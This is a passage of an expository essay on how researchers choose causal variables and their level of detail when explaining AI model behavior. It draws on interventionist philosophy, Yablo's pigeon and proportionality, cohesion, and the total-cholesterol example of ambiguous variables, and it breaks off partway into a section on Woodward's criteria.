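# Choosing variables and level of detail in causal descriptions of AI model behavior

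## Interventions, variables and why the choice of variables matters

A causal description of an AI model's behavior is a claim about which features of the input affect what the model does. For example, it might be that a chatbot refuses more requests when they mention a weapon, or that an image classifier labels a photograph "cat" because of the fur and would do so whatever the outline. Researchers test such claims by changing the input, running the model again and comparing the outputs. They have to choose which features to change and which outputs to count as the same behavior, and different choices can lead to different causal conclusions about the same model. This problem existed before AI. Psychologists who treat intelligence as a single quantity are likely to disagree about its causes with psychologists who divide it into several abilities, even if both groups test the same people.

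### Causes as handles

Such experiments fit the interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward set out in *Making Things Happen* (2003) and for which the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed much of the mathematics. On this account, X causes Y when some possible intervention on X would change Y, or at least the probabilities of Y's values. X and Y are variables, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* defines as properties or quantities that can take at least two values. Whether a person smokes is a variable, and so is the language of a prompt (the text a user gives a model). The second value matters because, as White and Garcez (2021) stress in *Counterfactual Instances Explain Little*, explaining something causally on Woodward's view always means explaining why it happened rather than some alternative,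 so a proposed cause explains nothing until an alternative to it is stated.

An intervention sets a variable to some value from outside and leaves everything that is not downstream of it as it was. Pearl writes do(x) for "X has been set to x". The notation marks the difference between setting a value and merely observing it, and the usual illustration is a barometer. Low air pressure causes both a low reading and a storm, so a low reading is evidence of a storm:

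P(storm | reading is low) > P(storm)

But anyone who pushes the needle down by hand learns nothing about the weather:

P(storm | do(reading is low)) = P(storm)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions, proposed by Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock, that a manipulation of X must meet to count as an intervention. The manipulation alone must fix the value of X. It must not affect Y by a route that bypasses X, and nothing that affects Y by such a route may cause the manipulation. It must also leave the values of Y's other causes unchanged. A drug trial without a placebo breaks the second condition, because getting a pill may help patients recover, whatever is in it. Experiments on language models can go wrong in the same way, for example when someone translates a request into French to test the effect of language and also makes it more polite.

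The size of an effect is a difference between two settings of the cause, in stated circumstances B:

effect of changing X from x′ to x = E[Y | do(x), B] − E[Y | do(x′), B]

where E stands for the average value of Y. The circumstances belong in the formula because the effect of X often depends on what else is going on.

Woodward holds that an explanation should contain a generalization about how Y would vary as X varied, not just one such contrast. White and Garcez apply this to a bank whose automated system denies a loan to a Mr Jones, who earns $32,000 and would have got the loan at $35,000. This contrast may be useful to Mr Jones, but it leaves open whether income made any difference below $35,000, or whether $34,000 and a business degree would have been enough. An explanation also leaves out factors that make no difference. For example, a man who takes birth control pills does not become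 pregnant, but the pills don't explain this, since he would not have become pregnant without them.

None of this settles what grain a variable should have, meaning how finely it should divide the possibilities. Income in dollars, for example, has a finer grain than income above or below $35,000. A variable can be too coarse. Suppose Y equals 3 only when X is exactly 1.5, and X is in fact 1.5. On the interventionist reading, the fact that X lies between 1 and 3 does not explain why Y equals 3, since nearly every other way of putting X in that range would have given a different Y. Variables whose values can be produced in several ways, with different effects, are called "ambiguous", and they cause trouble well beyond toy cases. Finer variables avoid this problem and let us answer more questions about what would have happened if things had been different, which seems to push the interventionist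 toward as much detail as possible. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, blames a lack of effective constraints on variables, and argues that Woodward's account therefore cannot show why the fairly abstract explanations of biology or economics are sometimes the best ones. One attempt to supply a constraint is Stephen Yablo's requirement of proportionality, that a cause include what the effect needed and leave out detail that made no difference.

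### Prompts in, categories out

Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, are convenient subjects for interventions. An experimenter can change one word of a prompt and rerun the same model many times, and earlier runs don't affect later ones. Because the models usually pick their words partly at random, a single reply to each version is weak evidence of what the change did. The experimenter therefore samples many replies to each version, sorts them into behavioral categories (classes of output that count as the same behavior), and compares how often each category occurs.

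Karvonen, Ong and colleagues automated this procedure in *Would this change your answer?* (2026). In one of their cases, a user asked Gemma-3-27B, a Google model, to explain a script containing a function called randomNum, with parameters named max and min. The model's explanation gave the range of randomNum(10, 2) as 2 to 9. The code multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, which gives 2 to 11. The model misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies. When the investigators renamed the parameters a and b and left the arithmetic unchanged, it misstated the range in 1 of 30.

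At that point the cause could still have been the particular words "max" and "min". But further edits showed that "upper" and "lower" also triggered the error, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it, so the investigators settled on a coarser variable, whether the names suggest a range. For their test questions based on such cases, Karvonen and colleagues counted an edit as changing a behavior if it moved the behavior's rate by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if it moved the rate by 15 points or less. They also excluded edits that altered several variables at once.

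### One set of replies, two conclusions

The sorting can matter a great deal, as a hypothetical example shows. An experimenter wants to know whether a chatbot's answers depend on who is asking. She writes 400 prompts that ask for the maximum safe dose of a sedative, identical except for an opening line in which the user states their job.

| Job stated | Prompts | Replies that give the dose | Replies that give it with no warning |
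|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 100 | 90 | 80 |
| Nurse | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Judge | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Bus driver | 100 | 10 | 0 |

She first sorts the prompts by the prestige of the job. Surgeons and judges get the dose in 100 of 200 cases, and so do nurses and bus drivers. Prestige has no effect, and if she considered only prestige, she may well report that the model ignores what users say about their work. A colleague, whose arithmetic is equally correct, sorts the same replies by whether the job is in health care and finds that health care workers get the dose in 180 of 200 cases and the others in 20 of 200, an effect of 80 percentage points.

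A third sorting is in a way worse, because it looks like a success. Suppose we add 100 prompts that mention no job, and the model gives the dose in 10 of them. Stating a job now appears to raise the rate from 10% to 50%. But the 50% is an average over jobs that matter and jobs that don't. If three of the four jobs had been medical, with the same rate of 90%, the average would have been 70%. And a judge who acted on the finding by stating their job would be no more likely to get the dose.

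The same problem arises with the outputs. If the behavior is "gives the dose with no warning", prestige does make a difference, because the model does this 80 times out of 200 for the surgeons and judges but 20 times out of 200 for the nurses and bus drivers. The earlier null result depended on putting answers with and without a warning in one category.

In any study of this kind, researchers have to decide which features of the input to treat as causes and how to divide the outputs into behaviors. They have to make these decisions together, because a variable that suits one category of behavior can be useless for another.

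One standard for settling them is whether the variable matches the distinctions the model itself draws. This can sound mysterious, but it has a plain behavioral meaning: the model's outputs change when the variable changes, and not otherwise. That makes two requirements. Moving from one value to another should change the rate of the behavior, and swapping one input for another with the same value should leave the rate alone. Take "gives the dose" as the behavior and the four stated jobs as the range of inputs:

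- Prestige fails both requirements. The rate is the same for high and low prestige, yet a surgeon and a judge, who share a value, get very different treatment.
- The exact job meets the second requirement and fails the first, because the change from surgeon to nurse makes no difference.
- Health care or not meets both.

"Not otherwise" applies only if the comparison holds fixed other things that affect the rate, such as whether the request is for a dangerously large dose. The match also extends only to the inputs the experimenter tried. "Works in health care" and "is qualified to treat patients" sort these four jobs identically. Telling them apart would require a job such as hospital receptionist, which fits the first description but not the second. There may also be no English word for the division that fits best.

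### What is present in a network and what the network uses

Researchers can also look inside the model for the right variables. A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. These intermediate numbers are called activations. A list of a thousand numbers is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and a direction is a line in that space along which some feature appears to vary. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) describes a common way to find a direction, which is to run the model on prompts that express the feature and on prompts that do not, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other.

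Researchers use directions mainly for probing and steering. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a feature from the activations, often along a single direction. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, to see whether its behavior changes. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) explains that steering does not change the model's parameters (the stored numbers that training adjusts). Fine-tuning, which trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of examples, normally does change them, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) notes that fine-tuning usually needs more data than steering.

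A successful probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters spelling a word into a pond. With good enough equipment, one could work out the word from the ripples, but nobody would conclude that the pond represents the word. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) points out that a probe can also score well by memorizing which words go with which label, so researchers test probes on random labels too.

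Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, tested whether information that can be decoded from a network is also used by it. They studied very small networks trained to close nested brackets in the right order. Probes could recover the nesting depth, meaning how many brackets are open at a given point, and in the harder versions of the task their readings correlated with the true depth at about 0.67. When the researchers erased the directions that carried depth, accuracy in those versions did not drop at all. When they instead blocked the link that carries information from an opening bracket to its matching closing bracket, accuracy on widely separated pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a link chosen at random. But a different intervention, on the step that computes which positions each bracket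 attends to, indicated that the depth directions do feed into that step, so whether a variable counts as used, like whether it counts as a cause, depends on the intervention.

The gap also appears in full-size models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could often identify a term's broader category from the activations of Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, but the corresponding directions had only weak control over the words the model predicted. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in image models that count objects. Probes recovered little about the count from some middle-layer activations, yet swapping those activations between images flipped the model's answer.

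Steering is an intervention, so it can show causal effects that a probe can't, but it does not identify the variable by itself. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If activations at some layer predict refusals, then refusal can be read from that layer. If setting those activations to a new value changes how often the model refuses, then they affect refusal under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the model has a single internal variable for refusal. The steering direction may mix several concepts, and other directions might work as well, so an experimenter who raises the refusal rate by steering still has to work out what the direction represents. Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence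 allowed.

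## A pigeon trained to peck at red: Yablo's proportionality

Sophie is a pigeon trained to peck at red things and nothing else. She sees a scarlet tile and pecks. It seems right to say she pecked because the tile was red, and slightly off to say she pecked because it was scarlet. Stephen Yablo used this example in 1992 to introduce proportionality. Philosophers still disagree about what is wrong with "scarlet", and about whether any rule that picks out "red" can avoid also picking out much stranger causes.

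Both words describe the tile correctly. Philosophers call red a determinable and scarlet one of its determinates, meaning that to be scarlet is to be red in a particular way. A property can be both. Red is also a determinate of colored, and scarlet is also a determinable that covers many exact shades.

### Enough for the effect, and required by it

Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, builds the criterion from a relation called screening off. One possible cause, x, screens off another, y, from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. Any cause then has to meet two conditions. It must be:

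- *enough for* its effect, which means that it screens off every more specific version of itself (nothing more was needed);
- *required by* its effect, which means that no less specific version of it screens it off (nothing less would have done).

Here is how red passes and scarlet fails:

1. Suppose the tile had been red without being scarlet, say crimson. Sophie would still have pecked, so red screens off scarlet. The same goes for any exact shade of red, so red is enough.
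2. Suppose the tile had been colored without being red, say blue. Sophie would not have pecked, so colored does not screen off red. Red is therefore required, and colored is not enough.
3. Scarlet is not required, because red is less specific than scarlet and, by step 1, screens it off.

A second pigeon was trained to peck at scarlet but at no other shade of red. She also pecks at the same tile, but she would not have pecked if it had been red without being scarlet. So red does not screen off scarlet, and red is not enough for her pecking. Scarlet is proportional to her pecking, as long as she pecks at every shade of scarlet.

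| Description of the tile | Pigeon trained on red | Pigeon trained on scarlet only |
|---|---|---|
| Colored | Not enough | Not enough |
| Red | Passes | Not enough |
| Scarlet | Not required | Passes |
| One exact shade of scarlet | Not required | Not required |

The two pigeons saw the same tile and did the same thing, but they would have responded differently to a crimson one. Nobody could tell from that trial alone whether to call the cause "red" or "scarlet". The same problem arises with the chatbot that gave the dose of a sedative to self-described surgeons and nurses alike. "The user claimed to be a surgeon" is too specific a description of the cause, just as "scarlet" is for the pigeon that pecks at any red. An experimenter who only tried surgeons couldn't know that.

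A property can fail the proportionality test and still be relevant. Yablo describes a pigeon trained to peck at crimson and asks whether anyone would seriously conclude that the redness of a crimson patch made no difference to her. A patch has to be red to be crimson, so redness was part of what this pigeon needed, though not all of it.

The test also needs more care than the three steps suggest. Rubenstein's survey of the debate, *Proportionality in Causation, Part II*, discusses a case involving a blindfold. "The tile was red and the pigeon had no blindfold on" is more specific than "the tile was red". If the tile had been red and the pigeon blindfolded, she would not have pecked. So if we apply the test literally, red is not enough either. One repair is to use the test only to compare finer and coarser descriptions of the same feature, with the circumstances held fixed. That works for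 tiles, but it assumes we can always tell a finer description of a feature from an added fact about its surroundings.

### Minds and brains

Yablo wanted the criterion to solve a problem about how minds cause behavior. When a woman with a headache winces, some state of her brain is already sufficient to make her wince, so it is unclear what the pain contributes. Many philosophers accept an exclusion principle, on which X is irrelevant to an outcome if factors distinct from X already guarantee it. The principle looks sensible in other cases. Yablo quotes a Ray Bradbury novel in which a boy points at the eastern sky at dawn and believes he is making the sun rise. His pointing is irrelevant because other factors already guarantee the sunrise. By the same principle, the pain seems irrelevant to the wince.

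Yablo replies that the pain and the brain state don't compete as causes, because the pain is related to the brain state roughly as red is to scarlet. Nobody thinks a tile's redness has no effects just because the tile is scarlet. Proportionality then gives a reason to prefer the pain as the cause of the wince. The woman would still have winced if she had had the same headache with a slightly different brain state, so the pain screens off the brain state, and the brain state is not required.

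Some philosophers reject the comparison. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) argues that mental and physical properties don't meet the conditions for being determinables and determinates. One condition is that determinates of the same determinable exclude each other, so a tile of a single color can't be both scarlet and crimson. If this argument is right, it is a problem for Yablo's defense of mental causes but not for the pigeon example, since scarlet is a way of being red.

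Yablo has good reason to compare a cause only with more and less specific versions of itself. If a cause had to screen off every other candidate and no other candidate could screen it off, there would be a 94% chance that none of four candidates qualified, assuming each comparison were as unpredictable as a coin toss. Proportionality helps us choose how specifically to describe a cause, but not whether to look at the tile's color or at how hungry the pigeon was.

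### Is "scarlet" false, or just less informative?

Suppose a bystander says that Sophie pecked because the tile was scarlet. On Yablo's view this claim is false, according to Woodward's *Proportionality*, a blog post on his book *Causation with a Human Face* (2021).

List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-reductive physicalism and the limits of the exclusion principle*, reach the same verdict by treating causes as difference-makers, meaning that the effect occurs when the cause is present and doesn't occur when it is absent. If the tile had not been scarlet, it might have been crimson, and Sophie would still have pecked, so its being scarlet made no difference. This depends on the alternatives. If the trainer's box held only scarlet and blue tiles, a tile that wasn't scarlet would have been blue, and both scarlet and red would make a difference. List and Menzies accept this dependence and conclude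 that whether a physical property keeps a higher-level one from being a cause is a contingent matter, and that in some cases the exclusion principle even favors the higher-level property.

The best argument for counting overly specific claims as false is that doing so solves other problems. A dog bites a terrorist's right hand, so he pushes the detonator with his left, and a bomb goes off. The bite caused him to push it with his left hand. If his pushing it with his left hand caused the explosion, it seems to follow that the bite caused the explosion, which is absurd, because without the bite he would have used his right. But if claims with too much detail are false, the chain breaks in the middle. His pushing the detonator, with whichever hand, caused the explosion, and the bite did not cause that. The woman's headache is similar. If "the brain state caused the wince" were true and merely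 uninformative, the wince would have two causes, and we would be back to asking what the pain adds. (As Rubenstein notes, this does not dispose of every exclusion argument. A critic can still say that the brain state was sufficient for the wince, whether or not we call it the cause.)

The best argument against the strict view is that it makes far too many ordinary causal claims false. Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* describes a picture hook that can hold up to 20 pounds. Someone hangs a 32-pound picture on it, and the picture falls. On the strict view, it is false that the picture's weighing 32 pounds caused it to fall, since 25 pounds would have been enough. It is also false on this view that drinking hemlock caused Socrates's death, since other poisons would have killed him too. Shapiro and Sober gave an abstract version of this objection in 2012. Suppose Y depends on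 X, Y equals 6 when X is either 3 or 22, and X is in fact 3. It is hard to believe that "X's being 3 caused Y to be 6" is false just because 22 would have given the same result.

Woodward agrees with Shapiro and Sober about this case and concludes that proportionality isn't a condition for truth. He distinguishes the fault of asserting a dependence that doesn't exist from the fault of omitting one that does. The first makes a causal claim false, as with "Sophie pecked because the tile was colored." "Sophie pecked because the tile was scarlet" has the second fault, since it omits the fact that other reds would have worked. It is still true, because changing the tile from scarlet to blue would have stopped the pecking. Omission comes in degrees, so on this view a claim can be more or less proportional.

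So both sides think a description is false when it is too general, and they disagree only about descriptions that are too specific. Vaassen (2022), in *Halfway Proportionality*, thinks both sides exaggerate and assesses the two halves of the principle separately, which seems sensible. Woodward seems right about how people ordinarily talk, since "the hemlock killed him" hardly sounds like an error. But Rubenstein (2023), in *Cohesive proportionality*, suggests that "cause" may cover two notions, a strict one that requires making a difference and a looser one that requires only being sufficient. If so, the two sides may partly be using "cause" in different senses.

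There is little evidence about what people actually say. Woodward knew of no study that had asked people to compare "red" with "scarlet", and of only one series of experiments on anything similar. Yunnwen Lien and Patricia Cheng published those experiments in 2000 and found a strong effect of considerations like proportionality. Kinney and Lombrozo, in *Going Against the Grain of Proportionality*, point out that people often settle for coarse generalizations, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", when they could give a finer one that mentions how much someone smokes.

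Another advantage of Woodward's approach is that it relies on interventions instead of on any true statement about what would have happened otherwise. Rubenstein's survey gives the example of a coin that makes a certain sound when it hits the floor. The sound depends on the coin's size and shape. But if the coin had had a different value, it would probably have been a different size and sounded different, so the sound also seems to depend on the coin's value. Screening off doesn't rule this out, because a coin's size and shape are not a way of having a value. Intervening on the value does, because the coin would sound the same if the government declared it to be worth twice as much and left the metal alone.

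### Scarlet rather than what?

Franklin-Hall points out that "the tile was scarlet" gives only one value of the cause. If the other value is "not scarlet", the variable is ambiguous, since a tile that isn't scarlet could be crimson, which gets a peck, or blue, which doesn't. Defenders of proportionality usually assume this reading, under which scarlet isn't proportional to pecking. But suppose the other value is cyan, a greenish blue. Then scarlet goes with pecking and cyan with not pecking, just as red and non-red do. In 2010 Woodward formulated proportionality as, roughly, a one-to-one match between the values of the cause and those of the effect. Both variables have that match, so the requirement doesn't favor red/non-red over scarlet/cyan.

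For any effect, you can describe the cause in as much detail as you like, pair it with an equally detailed alternative that would have changed the outcome, and get a very specific variable that passes the proportionality test.

An obvious reply is that "scarlet or cyan" has nothing to say about most tiles. We could add a requirement of exhaustivity, that the values of the cause should cover all the ways in which the effect, or its absence, might come about. Red and non-red now beat scarlet and cyan. But Sophie, like any real pigeon, will peck for other reasons. Suppose that she also pecks when someone gives her food, tickles her chin or electrically stimulates her cerebellum (a part of the brain). Then we can define a variable with the values "red tile, food, tickling or stimulation" and "none of these", and it covers more situations than red and non-red do:

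| Situation | Does she peck? | Scarlet / cyan tile | Red / non-red tile | Any of the four triggers / none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarlet tile | Yes | Scarlet | Red | Any |
| Crimson tile | Yes | Not covered | Red | Any |
| Cyan tile | No | Cyan | Non-red | None |
| No tile, chin tickled | Yes | Not covered | Not covered | Any |
| No tile, left alone | No | Not covered | Not covered | None |

By the combined standard, the best explanation of why Sophie pecked at a scarlet tile is that she saw something red or got food or had her chin tickled or had her cerebellum stimulated. Nobody would accept this explanation, and it is less informative about what happened than "red" is. Changing the second value to "no red tile" doesn't help, because that value includes the case in which someone tickles her chin and she pecks. The same problem arises when an ecologist explains a shortage of rabbits by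 a boom in foxes. By the combined standard, the ecologist should instead cite a boom in foxes or a flood or hunters or rabbit influenza or an earthquake that collapsed the warrens.

Franklin-Hall considers one more repair, preferring relationships that hold under a wide range of background conditions, which Woodward calls stability. The link from red tiles to pecking depends on light and working eyes. The link from the four-way disjunction also depends on the conditions for the other triggers, such as air that carries the smell of food, so stability favors red. But someone could write the background conditions into the variable: "a red tile in good light before a pigeon with working eyes, or food in moving air, or ...". The resulting variable is proportional, exhaustive and perfectly stable, but it amounts to "circumstances in which Sophie would peck". It therefore explains her pecking about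 as little as the doctors in Molière explained why opium causes sleep by citing its "dormitive virtue".

The scarlet-and-cyan half of this argument seems answerable. That variable supports a true claim that omits a great deal, which is the fault Woodward now finds in "scarlet". The other half is harder to answer. The giant disjunction omits nothing, so it would be the ideal cause if falsity and omission were the only possible faults.

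### Separate pathways and cohesive causes

So we need some limit on the variables. We could require them to stand for natural properties, which the philosopher David Lewis understood as properties that mark real divisions in the world. Franklin-Hall is wary of this because, if we identify natural properties by looking at the ones scientists use, we have said little more than that good explanations use the variables found in good science.

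Woodward also looks to scientific practice, but he wants the reasons behind scientists' choice of variables, not just a list of them. An experimenter can feed Sophie without showing her a tile, and show her a tile without feeding her. Food and color also affect her by different pathways. Scientists normally use separate variables for factors that differ in these two ways. Both considerations are on a longer list of criteria that Woodward has proposed. He also asks that a variable be a well-defined target for a single intervention, and "make it the case that the tile is red or her chin is tickled" does not describe one. Rubenstein objects that these criteria need a precise account of what counts as one pathway or one intervention.

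Woodward's two considerations also don't seem to cover some cases. In *Cohesive proportionality*, Rubenstein imagines a pigeon trained to peck at red tiles and green tiles. She sees a scarlet tile and pecks. "Red or green" is more general than red and still sufficient, so the tile's being red fails the proportionality test. Yet both colors affect her through her eyes, and an experimenter can't set them independently, because a tile that is red all over isn't green.

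Rubenstein's solution is to require that causes be cohesive. A cause must be sufficient for its effect, and as general as it can be while remaining cohesive. Cohesion depends on how similar properties are to one another. Colors, for example, form a space with dimensions of hue, saturation and brightness. Scarlet is a region of this space and red is a larger region around it, and each is connected, meaning that it is all one piece. Red-or-green is two separate pieces, so it isn't cohesive. "Red or tickled" isn't cohesive either, because no single space of properties contains both. Whether a property is cohesive doesn't depend on how we word it. "Red or orange" is cohesive despite the "or", because the two regions touch, and inventing the word "gred" for red-or-green wouldn't make it cohesive.

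Rubenstein's reply to the objection that similarity is as mysterious as naturalness is that scientists rely on similarity all the time. For example, they measure how strongly a neuron fires in response to various colors and draw a smooth curve through the results. Infinitely many other curves would fit the same points, and scientists can call one simpler than the others only because they already have an ordering of the colors along the axis.

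Cohesion resolves Shapiro and Sober's example. Connected regions on the number line are unbroken intervals, and 3 and 22 don't form one, so X's being 3 can be the cause and needn't be replaced with "3 or 22". Cohesion doesn't help with the picture hook, because the weights above 20 pounds do form an interval. On the strict version of Rubenstein's principle, it is therefore still false that the picture fell because it weighed 32 pounds. Anyone who finds that unbelievable still has a reason to side with Woodward about truth. Rubenstein is open to weaker versions, on which cohesion and generality trade off against each other or affect only how good an explanation is.

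Cohesion is also in tension with the aim of matching the distinctions that a system draws. The pigeon trained on two colors treats red and green alike and everything else differently. To predict her behavior, an experimenter needs to group red with green, which Rubenstein excludes. The two aims are compatible up to a point, since one can say that this tile's redness caused this peck and also that red and green are the colors she pecks at. But whether red and green count as separate regions may depend on whose color space we use. Rubenstein prefers the view that similarity comes from the roles that properties play in laws, including laws about how colors affect visual systems. If the pigeon could barely tell red from green, like a person with red-green color blindness, it would be odd to insist that the two colors lie far apart for her.

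### What a listener learns from "red"

We may not need this theory to explain why "scarlet" sounds wrong. In 2005 the philosopher Thomas Bontly argued that the preference for proportional causes comes from general features of how we use language, not from causation. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025) turn a similar idea into a calculation in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*.

Bob sees a pigeon peck at a scarlet tile and asks Alice why. Suppose there are only three colors: scarlet, crimson and blue. Bob knows that the pigeon's pecking depends on color and that scarlet is enough to make it peck. He doesn't know whether it also pecks at crimson or blue, which leaves four possible causal situations: it pecks at scarlet only, at scarlet and crimson, at scarlet and blue, or at all three. Bob wants to buy tiles for a demonstration. He scores 1 if he buys exactly the colors the pigeon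 pecks at and 0 otherwise. Alice knows that the pigeon pecks at scarlet and crimson, and she wants Bob to do well.

Suppose Bob starts out thinking the four situations are equally likely, and first takes whatever Alice says literally. He rules out the situations in which it would be false and guesses among the rest.

| "Because the tile is ..." | Colors she may peck at, if this is true | Bob's expected score |
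|---|---|---|
| scarlet | Scarlet only; scarlet and crimson; scarlet and blue; all three | 1/4 |
| red | Scarlet and crimson; all three | 1/2 |
| scarlet or blue | Scarlet and blue; all three | 1/2 |
| colored | All three | 1 |

A helpful speaker picks the true answer that gives Bob the highest score. So if the pigeon pecked at all three colors, Alice would say "colored". If it pecked at scarlet and blue, she would say "scarlet or blue", and if it pecked at scarlet and crimson, she would say "red". She would say "scarlet" only if the pigeon pecked at scarlet alone.

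Now suppose Bob knows Alice chooses her words this way. When he hears "red", he infers that the pigeon doesn't peck at blue, since otherwise Alice would have said "colored". He buys scarlet and crimson tiles and scores 1. If Alice had said "scarlet", he would have inferred that crimson doesn't work, bought only scarlet tiles and scored 0. Harding and colleagues measure how good an explanation is by how much it improves the listener's expected score. With no explanation, Bob would have guessed among four options and scored 1/4 on average. So "red" raises his expected score by 3/4, while "scarlet", although true, lowers it by 1/4.

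If Alice would rather avoid a clumsy phrase like "scarlet or blue", she may say "scarlet" even when blue works too. Bob should then be less sure what to infer from "scarlet". Clumsiness might also explain why nobody offers Franklin-Hall's list of triggers as an explanation, though it would not make the list a bad answer for everyone. Someone who needs the pigeon to peck in the next ten seconds, by any means, might be glad of the list. Someone who owned only scarlet and blue tiles would lose nothing by hearing "scarlet".

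The calculation supports Woodward's side of the dispute over truth. In the model, "because it is scarlet" is true in all four situations but is still a bad thing to say. So if the explanation sounds wrong, that is only weak evidence that it is false. Yablo's defenders can still cite the examples of the terrorist's left hand and the headache, which don't depend on what anyone says.

The model also assumes that Alice and Bob already have the right variable. Bob is unsure which colors matter, but he knows that color is what matters and how the colors divide up. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and add that explanations are often most useful when they introduce a variable the listener had never considered.

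## Total cholesterol: what makes a variable fit for causal use

Alice and Bob started with the right variable, color, but medical researchers who studied cholesterol and heart disease started with the wrong one, total cholesterol. Total cholesterol is roughly the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. LDL promotes heart disease, and researchers long believed that HDL prevents it. If they were right, two patients with the same total can have very different risks of heart disease, and a diet that lowers the total can help or harm, depending on which kind it lowers.

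Several drugs that raise HDL have since failed to prevent heart attacks, and many researchers now doubt that HDL itself protects anyone. The example holds even if HDL has no effect, because a rise in total cholesterol would still be harmful if it came from LDL and harmless if it came from HDL.

### One total, two risks

In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines work through the problem with invented numbers. HDL and LDL cholesterol are each either high or low. Total cholesterol is low if both are low, medium if only one is high, and high if both are high. In their population, 20% of people have high HDL and 40% have high LDL, and the two are independent.

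| HDL | LDL | Total | Share of population | Risk of heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 40% |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 10% |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 80% |
| High | High | High | 8% | 30% |

Suppose a doctor raises a patient's total cholesterol from low to medium. The risk of heart disease falls from 40% to 10% if she does it by raising HDL, but doubles to 80% if she does it by raising LDL. So P(heart disease | do(total = medium)) has no single value.

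Observing people wouldn't reveal this. Among people with a medium total, the rate of heart disease is (12 × 10% + 32 × 80%) / 44, or about 61%. That rate is correct for the population, but neither treatment would produce it. A randomized trial wouldn't reveal the problem either. A trial of a drug that raises HDL would find a risk of 10%, and its data wouldn't show that another drug with the same effect on the total would have led to a risk of 80%. Spirtes and Scheines would rather report the whole range, or "can't tell", or an average weighted by how likely each way of changing the total is.

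So total cholesterol is an ambiguous variable here. A cause has a definite effect (Spirtes and Scheines call it "determinate") if the effect is the same however someone produces the cause's value. For a total T made up of H and L, the effect on Y is definite if

P(Y | do(h, l)) = P(Y | do(h′, l′))

whenever the pairs (h, l) and (h′, l′) give the same total.

A sum can pass this test. In a second version of the example, the risk is 10% when both kinds are low, 30% when either one is high, and 80% when both are. A doctor who knows the total then doesn't need to know how much of it is each kind. Weichwald and Peters (2020), in *Causality in cognitive neuroscience*, make the same point with equations. If the outcome is H + L plus noise, only the total matters. This no longer holds if the outcome is H − L plus noise, because the average outcome is 2 when H = 3 and L = 1 but −2 when H = 1 and L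 = 3, although the total is 4 in both cases.

Whether a variable has a definite effect also depends on which effect we ask about, so it makes little sense to call a variable ambiguous without naming the effect. Spirtes and Scheines add a Disease 1, which 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL get. In the second version, total cholesterol has a definite effect on heart disease, but a medium total can still go with either rate of Disease 1, depending on HDL.

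Ambiguous variables also mislead software that infers causes from correlations. Suppose LDL causes a second disease, Disease 2. Both diseases are correlated with the total but not with each other. If the total caused either disease, the two diseases would normally be correlated, so an algorithm that assumes every intervention is unambiguous will wrongly rule out the total as a cause of either. But raising the total by raising HDL increases the risk of Disease 1 from 20% to 90%. Casini, Moneta and Capasso (2021), in *Variable Definition and Independent Components*, propose a way to detect such variables from the data. Weichwald and Peters suggest a simpler warning sign, a model that stops working when researchers apply it to new people or conditions. A model can also fail this way because it includes variables that don't cause the outcome at all, so the failure is a reason to re-examine the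 variables but doesn't prove that they are ambiguous.

### Bad variables and clumsy interventions

In 2008, epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that "does obesity shorten life?" is a badly posed question. People can lose weight through exercise or diet, and exercise probably lowers mortality more, even for the same weight loss. They recommended that researchers who want to inform policy study exercise and diet instead.

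*Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (Dong 2022) argues that the disagreement among obesity studies may differ from the problem with total cholesterol. Exercise may help the heart regardless of its effect on weight. If that is why the studies disagree, exercise is a poor intervention on obesity, because it also affects mortality in ways that don't depend on obesity. Obesity itself could still have a definite effect, which researchers might recover by estimating the separate benefit of exercise and subtracting it. A similar correction would not work for total cholesterol, because LDL and HDL are parts of the total, not side effects of changing it. An experimenter who holds HDL fixed while changing the total is just changing LDL. The remedy is to use LDL and HDL as separate variables.

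Dong's distinction seems right, and it carries over to language models. If translating a request into French also makes it more polite, the experimenter needs a better translation, but language may still be a suitable variable. She can't tell from inconsistent results alone whether the problem is the translation or the variable. For obesity, the answer depends on whether body fat harms health in much the same way however a person gained or lost it, which is a question for physiologists.

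Some researchers have wanted a stricter rule. The statistician Paul Holland held that only things that could be treatments in an experiment, such as drugs or diets, can be causes. Dong objects that this excludes every attribute of a thing, including its mass and chemical composition, whose effects scientists study all the time. Pearl goes the other way and defines the effect of obesity by an ideal do(x), so that the defects of real interventions don't matter. Dong has sympathy for this but thinks Pearl is too relaxed about race. People disagree about what race is, so "changing someone's race" could mean changing their genes, their upbringing or even who their ancestors were, and Dong advises against using race as a cause unless someone first makes the concept more precise. (Names that signal race to a language model are ambiguous too.)

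### Woodward's criteria

Woodward's criteria for choosing variables go some way toward meeting Franklin-Hall's complaint about the lack of constraints on them. The main ones are roughly these:

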